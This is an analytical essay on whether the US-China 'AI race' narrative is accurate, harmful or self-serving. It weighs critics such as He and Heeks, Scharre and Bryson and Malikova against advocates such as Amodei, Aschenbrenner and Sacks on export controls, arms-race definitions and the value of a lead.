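# Is the "AI Race" Story Self-Serving? The Scholarly Critique and Its Replies

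## What is the AI race narrative, and what do its critics claim?

The AI race narrative is the claim that countries, above all the United States and China, are in a contest over artificial intelligence that one side will win, and that the winner must not be the rival. Companies, officials and commentators, mostly American, have told some version of it since about 2017, usually to argue for public money, lighter regulation or limits on what China can buy. Since 2018, academics and civil-society groups have argued that the narrative is wrong about China and makes AI more dangerous. Many of them add that it serves the interests of the firms that repeat it.

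A very clear example appeared in The Washington Post on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, had bought a full-page ad telling the new president that "America must win the AI war." Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, interviewed him about it for the news site Semafor. The ad directed readers to a letter on Scale AI's website, which made five requests. Wang wanted the government to increase and redirect its AI spending, prepare the workforce, make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027, produce cheaper energy, and regulate AI sector by sector, with a federal standards agency developing ways to test AI systems. He argued that these steps were needed because Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer were.

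The request about money explains why people argue over letters like this one. Wang wrote that leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into computing power, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the government put roughly 90% into algorithms. He asked the government to move towards the industry's split. Scale sells data, which hundreds of thousands of contractors label and generate for training AI, so the plan for beating China would also have sent public money towards Scale's line of business. Albergotti knew that some critics would call this "self-interested hype" but thought that reading was a huge mistake, given what the US stood to lose by taking AI lightly.

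### What would winning mean?

People who believe there is an AI race disagree about where it ends. In one version, the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Whoever reaches it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good. The competitors in this version are mostly frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. Their models need very large numbers of advanced chips, so the natural way to hold China back is through export controls, which are legal limits on selling such chips, chip-making equipment or AI models abroad.

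In the other version, winning means diffusion, the spread and everyday use of a technology across an economy or the world, rather than building the most advanced technology. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by a critic of the narrative in the AI publication Transformer, quotes David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's AI adviser, as saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

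These versions support opposite policies on chips. Selling the best American chips to Chinese laboratories looks reckless if the goal is AGI, but can look sensible if the goal is market share. Sacks made the market-share case when he argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to make its own. Both policies are called winning the race, which makes the narrative hard to refute, since evidence against one version may not count against the other.

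Critics take much of their vocabulary from international relations. An arms race is a rapid build-up of military power by rivals reacting to each other. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) argues that "AI arms race" and "AI cold war" securitise AI in a way that "AI race" or "AI competition" need not.

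### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 slowdown dispute

Accounts of the AI race usually start in July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan for AI up to 2030. DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), gives the goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by that year. The plan also calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and speaks of building a first-mover advantage, so the language of contest did not come only from the United States. But it also says that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Much of it concerns ageing, medicine, schools and factories. A reader in Washington could see it as a challenge, or as a development plan by a country that thought it was behind.

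According to Transformer, US technology and defence circles took the first reading. The talk hardened in 2018. He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an article in Wired that October by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer. Thompson and Bremmer pointed to an essay by Henry Kissinger and a White House summit on AI, and wrote that by midsummer talk of a new cold war arms race was all over the American media. Academics began to reply that same year, when Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that race rhetoric carried its own dangers.

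Policy caught up over the next few years. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, reported in 2021 that the US was not sufficiently prepared. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and Transformer describes how the AGI version of the race then took hold among senior officials, some of whom came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever reached it first would keep the lead. (The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded two of the research organisations that it names as influences on that administration.)

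On 20 January 2025, the day of the inauguration, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed on a par with some of the leading American ones. On 27 January Nvidia, the American company whose chips most developers depend on, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, repeated the comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere". Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared these official accounts with discussion on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia H800s, chips deliberately made less powerful so that they could be sold in China under US rules. American officials took the chips as evidence that the export controls were leaky, while Xinhua's writers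 took them as evidence that the blockade had failed. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered, but noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

That summer the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying the US is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI".

By September 2026 some of the companies that had prospered under this story wanted to slow down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow development so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that the US led China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Sacks told the company heads that if they did not want to build superintelligence,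 they could simply agree not to. Critics had suspected people who promoted the race of self-interest, and now people who wanted to slow it faced the same suspicion. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Trump and his allies dismissing the calls as overblown or self-serving.

The two governments still agreed later that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

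### Four claims that critics often merge

*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams in October 2026, makes several claims in its title. "Dangerous" is a claim about the story's consequences, while "dishonest" means both that the story is untrue and that the people telling it know this or don't care. There are four such claims, which need different evidence, and a lot of writing on the subject moves between them without saying so.

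- Accuracy: the narrative is false, or badly exaggerated. To show this, a critic has to compare what the two countries can do, and look at Chinese plans, budgets and actions for signs of what Beijing is after.
- Harm: telling the story makes things worse, for instance by weakening safety work or wrecking cooperation. Here the critic needs actual decisions that the race argument changed, plus some reason to think they would have gone differently without it.
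- Benefit: the people who spread the story gain from it. Contracts, share prices and defeated bills are mostly on the public record, but a critic still has to show that the story brought the gain, since a company can also win a contract by having a good product. One possible gain is regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the firms they govern, for example by keeping out newer rivals.
- Motive: they spread the story because they expect to gain. This is the hardest to establish. Private documents would help, as would a record of people changing their line when their interests changed. It counts against the claim if people with nothing to gain say the same thing.

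Some invented scenarios about Wang's letter show that each of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose Chinese models were still a year behind, Wang sincerely believed otherwise, and the White House never read the letter. Then only the inaccuracy claim is true. If he was right and sincere, but officials hurrying to keep up approved an untested system that failed badly, and Scale earned nothing, only the harm claim is true. If he was right and sincere, the government moved its money towards data as he asked, Scale got a share, and the public got good value, only the benefit claim is true. Now suppose Wang cared nothing about China and wrote purely to win contracts, but his facts were correct, the policy did good, and the contracts all went to a competitor. Then the motive claim is true and the benefit claim is false, because a motive requires only an expected gain.

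Scale's $249 million deal with the Department of Defense dated from 2022, so it cannot show that the 2025 advertisement worked. Wang had warned about Chinese AI for years, which might suggest conviction, but he was also selling to the Pentagon for some of that time. Albergotti attributes some of Wang's outlook to growing up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the national laboratory. The evidence fits sincere and calculating motives about equally well. The Transformer article sensibly grants that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns" and argues about whether the race narrative is accurate and harmful, whatever their motives.

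The race narrative can change the facts that would test it. Liu and Widder describe a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, and officials then cite the results as proof of the race. Their best example is the H800. US controls led to a weaker chip for the Chinese market, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and that success became an argument for more controls. They conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". That seems too strong, because four audiences can interpret one chip in four ways while two governments really do compete over it, and a contest that began as talk is still a contest once both sides have spent money on it. But the loop does show that today's rivalry doesn't settle whether the early warnings were right when people made them.

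### The scholarly literature, as He and Heeks surveyed it

He and Heeks published their survey in October 2025 in St Antony's International Review, an international relations journal. They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for "AI cold war", screened the results by title and then by content, and excluded anything that used the phrase outside international relations or about other pairs of powers, such as Russia and the West. That left 62 publications, none later than 2024. Too many policy papers contained the phrase to search systematically, so He and Heeks prioritized documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks, and found some of these through the scholarly articles' references.

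He and Heeks sort the literature into a camp that affirms the idea of an AI cold war and a camp that criticises it. Affirming authors argue from security: most AI has both civilian and military uses, it spreads more easily than missiles do, and the United States and China are both investing heavily in military versions. A smaller group, which He and Heeks call "critical-affirmatory", accepts part of this argument but still objects to the narrative. *Is There an AI Cold War?* (Bryson and Malikova, 2021) belongs to this group. It grants that genuine security concerns lie behind some of the talk, but disputes the picture of two superpowers with everyone else as bystanders. In its data, the European Union was level with China in patents held by AI firms.

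Critics make three claims. One is that the race narrative exaggerates China's strength. They recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, Soviet leads over the US that turned out to be fictional, and they cite counts such as 61 notable machine-learning models from the US against 15 from China. The Cold War precedent is a fair warning about American habits, but it doesn't establish whether the current estimate of China is inflated. The 62 publications also all predate DeepSeek's R1.

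Other critics focus on the interests of large technology companies and defence contractors, and they tend to blur the difference between benefiting from the race story and spreading it in order to benefit. Bryson and Malikova only ask whether some of the talk might "be intended to disrupt new regulation", while others assert that it is. Some of these critics think the people spreading the story at least partly believe it. The pattern also differs by country. In China, according to the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, it is the central government that treats AI as a security matter, to mobilise local officials, firms and the public.

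The remaining criticism is that the race narrative is dangerous. Critics fear that each side's militarisation encourages the other's, that joint research and joint rules become harder to achieve, that scientists of Chinese descent in the US come under suspicion, and that smaller countries will have to pick a side.

He and Heeks call their survey a narrative review, which affects how strongly it can support the argument. *Narrative Reviews in Contemporary Medical Literature*, an overview from a field where the method is very common, defines such a review as a synthesis that is "not explicitly systematic". *Systematic reviews and other types of synthesis* explains that a systematic review, by contrast, answers a set question with a standardised and transparent method and guards against bias in choosing what to read. He and Heeks report their search terms, which many narrative reviews don't,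 but they relied on their own judgement to choose the policy papers.

The search keyword may well have tilted the sample towards critics too. "AI cold war" is a loaded and fairly rare phrase. In the working paper *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, Heeks and He (2024) counted 12 Google Scholar sources containing it for 2019 and 24 for 2023, and the journal article gives 32 for 2024. Plenty of people who think the US must stay ahead would write "competition" or "leadership" instead, and the search would have missed them. He and Heeks also don't report how many of the 62 publications fall into each camp. Their survey is a good guide to which arguments exist, but it isn't evidence that most scholars reject the race narrative.

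## Why do many officials and developers say the race must be won?

Officials and AI developers disagree about what winning would mean, but most of their arguments for it follow the same outline:

1. Advanced AI will give a country great economic and military power.
2. An authoritarian state with the lead in AI would use it to repress its own people and coerce other countries.
3. If the United States and its allies held back, China would not.
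4. So democracies must stay ahead.

The first and third premises are predictions, so evidence can support or weaken them. The second is partly a prediction about the Chinese government, but it also includes the claim that it is better for democracies to hold this power than for China to hold it. That claim is a value judgement, so facts about chips or benchmarks cannot settle it.

The conclusion also depends on racing turning out better than the alternatives even after China reacts, a premise advocates often leave out. Mateusz, writing for the think tank Convergence Analysis in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), calls this the "race optimality thesis" and points out that an arms race can leave both sides worse off, even if one ends up relatively stronger.

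According to Mateusz, two essays from 2024 did the most to spread the argument. One, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, is mostly about the good that AI could do. The other is *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who expected superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) within years and wrote that "the United States must win".

### Why would a Chinese lead be so bad?

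Dictators need soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and people refuse some orders. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and software could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Aschenbrenner adds that robotic soldiers loyal to one leader would end the risk of coups and uprisings, so a dictatorship might last permanently.

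The evidence about repression at home is solid. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay about two possible futures for the year 2028, points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data against ethnic minorities. A government that does this with today's AI would probably do more with better AI. The evidence about coercion abroad is weaker. Anthropic cites Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies, and the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But Amodei wants the US military to have advanced AI too, so acquiring military AI can't show much about a country's intentions. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend.

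The Chinese government also wouldn't need a lead to repress its own population with AI. It could do so with AI that was a year behind, and Amodei accepts that this could happen even if rival powers were evenly matched. So Chinese repression is a reason for the US to lead only if the US could use its lead to stop it. Amodei thinks a dominant coalition of democracies could "contain" autocracies and limit such abuses, but he gives few details.

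Aschenbrenner's defence of the value judgement is better than the usual one. He writes that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and wants societies to keep the ability to correct their mistakes. This defence depends on US voters remaining able to remove their government, even while it holds more power than any government before it, but doesn't require anyone to trust a particular president.

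A critic in the magazine Current Affairs finds Amodei's picture of good democracies against bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", given what the US military was doing at the time. The criticism leaves out part of Amodei's view. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about, but he puts democracies with advanced AI second and AI companies like his own fourth. He wants democracies to rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He still concludes that they should arm themselves with AI, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that do.

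### Why not agree to slow down?

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that once both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also believe that a lag of a few months could be permanent. Each would have a strong reason to cheat, and a cheater could win before the other side responded. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the US and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more.

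This is a serious argument, but it assumes that a short lead would be decisive. If a few months made little difference, a country would gain less by cheating, and a treaty would be easier to keep. In Aschenbrenner's version, the third premise therefore depends on an extreme form of the first.

Both 2024 essays propose getting ahead and then making a deal. Amodei calls his plan an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. His model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept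 the same offer. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant, though he calls the strategy his "current guess".

Aschenbrenner would wait longer, until it is clear that the US will win, before offering China a deal. The US would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He wants the US to have a lead of about two years, partly because he thinks it would leave time for safety work.

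The physicist Max Tegmark replied that the entente strategy is "fundamentally flawed" and against America's security interests. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, Tegmark calls it a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. Amodei's plan depends on whoever builds the most powerful AI being able to control it, and he thinks a hurried race makes such control unlikely.

A plan that ends with an offer to China also needs an American government willing to make one, and a government in the lead may not be. In September 2026, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump turned down cooperation with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Anthropic, like Aschenbrenner, wants a lead partly because it would make talks with China more productive, while Trump treated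 the lead as a reason not to cooperate. His government did agree to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Berkowitz reported that week, so his position was less absolute than it sounded.

### What keeps China close behind?

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both want the US to stay ahead, but they disagree about where China is weak. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought chips wouldn't hold China back for long. Huawei's best AI chip seemed only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and he expected electricity and construction to become the main limits on the largest data centres. In a decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the entire US had. It lacked the best algorithms but could steal them, because American laboratories had such poor security, so his most urgent demand was to lock them down.

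Two years later, Anthropic wrote that China had the talent, energy and data but not enough chips. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who blamed export controls for their shortage.

Yet Anthropic put the American lead in model quality at only "several months" or more. The essay offers two explanations for why the lead isn't larger if computing power matters so much. One is that Chinese companies get American chips despite export controls. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Export law covered chip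 sales but not remote use. The other is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

The company makes three requests:

- tighter controls on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chip-making equipment;
- action against distillation, including a law making clear that it is illegal when done this way;
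- government support for exporting American AI.

In its first scenario for 2028, policymakers have done this and the US leads by 12 to 24 months. In the second, they haven't, and Chinese models are a few months behind, cheap, and popular in poorer countries. Anthropic's introduction to the essay describes the second scenario as one with Chinese firms "even overtaking America". In the scenario itself, Chinese models are still slightly worse, but China might gain the advantage by putting them to use faster.

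The evidence that China is short of chips seems strong, but the evidence that loopholes and distillation explain the small gap is weaker, because Anthropic doesn't estimate how much either contributes. Chinese researchers may also have learned to do more with fewer chips. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes a lot of computing power, and that Chinese improvements haven't made up for the shortage so far. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American technology, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). If Anthropic is right, the gap should widen as that loophole closes, so tighter controls would partly test its explanation.

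In one essay, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it thinks the word wrongly suggests a finish line, and it prefers to talk of an ongoing contest for advantage. The objection matters because a contest with no finish line can't be won once and for all. Yet in the same essay, Anthropic calls the competition "in large part a race for compute".

### Winning by market share

In a June 2025 speech reported by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, David Sacks said that if American technology made up about 80% of the world's computing power in five years' time, "that means that we won". He accepted that AI has military uses and that losing would shift the balance of power. But his version of the race does not require a decisive advantage. Two months later, Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported, he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because competing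 models were performing at similar levels and none was far ahead.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, likewise said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share", and defended selling American chips to China by arguing that each sale took revenue from Huawei. Amodei had argued at the same event that the chips would improve Chinese models, which would then compete with American ones for market share. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports the exchange.

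This dispute is mostly empirical and depends on whether Chinese AI companies gain more from the chips than Huawei loses from the competition. Anthropic notes that Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the export controls, so it is hard to blame the controls for China's efforts. In support of Krishnan's view, China had just told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, which would make sense if Beijing also thought American sales were hurting Huawei.

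Amodei is much harsher about the market-share argument in his essays. He compares it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The comparison works only for readers who already agree that advanced AI is like a weapon, which is the point in dispute. But both camps want to export American AI, which is Anthropic's third request, so they disagree mainly about whether China should be a customer.

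If winning means gaining market share, though, it is harder to justify saying that the race must be won, because a company or country that loses customers can win them back. The race Sacks describes is a good reason to build better products and more power stations, but it isn't obviously an emergency.

### Race advocates who want regulation

Some people who talk about beating China, including Sacks, want less regulation, though critics sometimes write as if all of them do. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks worried that "1,200 different AI laws" in the states could lose the US the race (Fortune, 2026). *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could waste it. A month later, after a strong new Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared, he complained about bans on data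 centres and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz likewise puts beating China ahead of regulating AI safety.

Amodei wants both to beat China and to regulate AI. In his mid-2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for tighter export controls and for rules modelled on those for aircraft. Outside testers would have to check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Aschenbrenner's position on regulation is less clear. He wants far stricter security at the laboratories and imagines delaying for six months at a critical moment to make sure a system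 is safe, but he also worries that "unreasonable regulation" would let China overtake.

Sacks and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions about regulation from the rivalry with China. Sacks thinks regulation would erase the American lead, while Anthropic thinks a bigger lead would make regulation easier, because governments in a close race are afraid to slow their own companies down. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* calls the race "an all-purpose card to play" in debates about AI policy, and these examples support that description. Accepting that the US should stay ahead of China doesn't settle whether AI companies need more rules.

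### Is a lead decisive?

The case for winning the race depends heavily on how much a lead would achieve. Almost any sacrifice or risk might be worth it if whoever gets ahead will dominate everyone else for good, but if a lead is merely useful, governments can weigh it against safety, money and good relations with China.

Aschenbrenner makes the most detailed case that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He suggests that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring more than ten years of progress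 at the ordinary rate, so a lead of two or three years would be enough for a similarly one-sided victory.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends almost entirely on how much AI speeds up military progress. If AI only doubled the pace, a three-year lead would be worth six ordinary years, far less than the gap in 1991. Aschenbrenner grants that "many frictions" could slow progress. Amodei goes further, comparing a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He imagines 100 million AI geniuses working on areas such as strategy, drones and weapons research, but doesn't show how they would produce several centuries of military progress in three years.

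Unlike Iraq, China also has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably overcome a nuclear deterrent by locating submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors. Amodei says only that he isn't sure the deterrent would hold and that the stakes are too high to rely on it. That is a sensible reason not to let China get far ahead, but a poor basis for the entente. The entente is supposed to end with rivals giving up because they can't win, and a Chinese government that trusted its missiles could refuse.

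Mateusz doubts that even overwhelming force could impose one country's values on another. The US was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the lasting political results it wanted. Amodei or Aschenbrenner could answer that those armies didn't have AI surveillance or millions of drones. But a democracy that governed a defeated country with such tools would be running the sort of regime they want to prevent.

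The other route to a decisive lead is AI that builds better AI. Amodei fears a "runaway advantage", in which the leader's models speed up its own research and the gap keeps growing. That hadn't happened between the US and China by mid-2026, when Anthropic and Sacks both measured the American lead in months. It could happen later, since the effect should grow as AI does more of the research. But distillation makes a runaway lead harder to keep, because a company that sells access to its best model also lets rivals copy it. A runaway leader might therefore have to keep its best models to itself.

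China may also believe that a lead would be decisive, which would give it a strong reason to sabotage or attack American AI projects before it was too late. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous", at least initially, but recommends racing anyway because he thinks losing would be worse.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that a lead matters. When Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A few months' lead gave defenders time to fix their software, which is valuable even if China catches up afterwards.

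## Is "arms race" an accurate name for competition in AI?

In a Democratic presidential debate in late 2019, Andrew Yang said that the US was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". He cited China's access to data and its spending on research as evidence, according to Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*. Data and research spending are not weapons. Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, the introduction to a special issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected that AI is many technologies and that most of their uses are probably not military.

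The philosopher Peter Asaro asked this question in the title of a 2019 law journal article, *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* Later critics cite him for the point that people who speak of an arms race assume states care only about security and only compete with each other. That assumption doesn't fit China's 2017 plan, which also covers ageing and schools. But states can have other interests and still be in an arms race. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other while they built battleships before 1914. We therefore need a test to decide whether states are in an arms race.

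### Does military spending pass the test?

Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "there is no AI arms race." He uses a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, under which two or more countries with roughly comparable capabilities must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10%, and sometimes as much as 20 to 25%.

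Scharre accepts that the US and China are arguably comparable enough, and rivals enough, for an arms race, but he thinks military spending on AI is too low to count as one. He cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget of more than $700 billion.

That figure is a share of the budget, while Wallace's test is about growth, and even a small item can grow quickly. Scharre doesn't work out what the share implies for growth. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in one year, that would have added only 0.7 percentage points to the growth of its total budget. To lift total growth from 5% to 10%, it would have needed about $35 billion more for AI, or eight times what it was spending. So AI spending was too small in 2020 to produce an arms race in Wallace's sense, at least on the American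 side.

Scharre gives no figure for China, although the definition requires two countries. A test based on total spending also works better for battleships than for software. If rivals could gain a lot of military power from cheap programs, they could race hard without a large increase in their total spending. Scharre acknowledges that other scholars use different thresholds and some use none. In a later interview written up by Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever organisation learns to use the technology.

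Wallace's exclusion of domestic causes also matters for the argument about self-interest. Some critics believe companies looking for contracts drive much of the military enthusiasm for AI. If they are right, military spending on AI could grow by 25% a year and still not be an arms race by this definition.

Scharre also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. This is a convincing reason not to call the competition an arms race, but it doesn't make falling behind any less serious, and the history he recounts suggests it makes falling behind more serious. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, and rose by 7% in Russia, which didn't. China's share of world manufacturing fell from roughly a third in 1790 to 6% in 1900. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's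 land.

### What Scharre still worries about

Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, and he thinks it is dangerous. One danger is speed. A country that automates more of its military decisions can act faster, so its rivals automate too, until battles move faster than commanders can follow. Wars could then escalate without anyone intending it, and be harder to stop. He compares this with high-frequency trading, which has contributed to sudden market crashes. Regulators responded by making exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt fighting between two armies in the same way.

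Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but allows a looser use of it. Biologists apply it to predators and prey that keep adapting to each other, and he grants that an "arms race in speed" would fit that meaning.

He also fears that armies will deploy AI before testing it properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows that a military in a hurry will skip tests, but not that foreign competition causes this, since the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

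Scharre wants the US to keep adopting military AI, but to test it much better and talk to rivals about the risks. He also wants officials to stop claiming that there is an AI arms race, because other governments might respond by cutting their own tests short.

### An innovation race instead?

*Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), an article by Stefka Schmid and three colleagues in the journal Geopolitics, draws on 34 strategy papers from China, the US and the EU to propose the term "geopolitical innovation race" instead. It defines an arms race, without a spending threshold, as a contest between unified states over a weapon, for the sake of security, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It describes a geopolitical innovation race as one in which governments steer networks of companies and universities, seeking wealth and status as well as security. In such a race, the technology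 has many uses and everyone can gain from some cooperation.

Three of the four summarised their findings in German in Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*. The papers fit the second description better, though imperfectly. Chinese documents occasionally mention AI weapons such as "killer bees", and American ones mention military uses, but all three governments mostly write about AI as a key technology for the economy and society. The EU mostly favours cooperation, while the US measures success by its lead over others. All three play down how much their AI industries depend on links abroad.

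Public strategy papers are good evidence of how governments want to be seen, but weak evidence of what their armies are doing. The papers the German summary cites also date from 2017 to 2021, before the American export controls. Governments may fit the arms-race description better now.

Schmid and colleagues recommend dropping "arms race" because it oversimplifies and could encourage escalation. Their reading of strategy papers supports the first reason but can't test the second, which is a prediction about what governments would do if people talked differently. They also keep the word "race" in their own term.

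### Are there only two competitors?

Talk of an arms race also suggests a contest between two superpowers. Bryson and Malikova started checking that idea partly because of a slide comparing large technology companies in the US, the EU and China, which an academic had tweeted that he had shown to twenty Dutch ambassadors. The slide made China look about as strong as the US because somebody had grouped all the Asian companies together and labelled them "China".

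Bryson and Malikova made their own list of every company that registered at least two international patents in 2019 in a category covering much of AI, and looked up each company's market value on 10 September 2020. They counted subsidiaries under their parent company, so DeepMind's patents went to Alphabet, and had students repeat the work as a check. They compared the US, China, the European Economic Area (the EU and a few neighbours, without Britain or Switzerland) and the rest of the world.

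They found that Europe matched China in patents, and that on both measures the US was far ahead of China, Europe and the rest of the world combined. The rest of the world came second, ahead of China and Europe combined.

He and Heeks later reported the market values as $1.5 billion for China and $9.8 billion for the US. These figures can't be right, since Alphabet alone was worth about a trillion dollars in 2020. Bryson and Malikova plotted market value in thousands of euros, so the totals are almost certainly €1.5 trillion and €9.8 trillion. A note in their paper makes a similar mistake, giving the European total, with the software company SAP added, as €586,961,000. That makes sense only in thousands, as about €587 billion. The mistakes don't affect the ratio of American to Chinese market value, which was about 6.5 to 1.

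The comparison has other problems that do affect the result. Huawei was among the top fifteen patent holders but isn't listed on a stock exchange, so it isn't counted in China's market value. Bryson and Malikova also left out most public research institutes. Some strong companies avoid patents because patents would require them to publish their methods, and share prices follow investor fashion. Several countries known for offensive hacking don't appear in the data. Bryson and Malikova acknowledge that they haven't proved there is no new cold war.

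Malikova and Bryson, who published the data, also had a side in the argument. They state in their dataset, *AI-related patents (WIPO, category G06N) and market capitalisation by companies* (2020), that its purpose includes "counteracting" talk of an AI cold war. Malikova worked for the European Commission's competition department. The article discloses her job, and anyone can check the data. But a regulator has interests too, so if a company's interests are a reason to look harder at its claims about China, this research deserves the same scrutiny.

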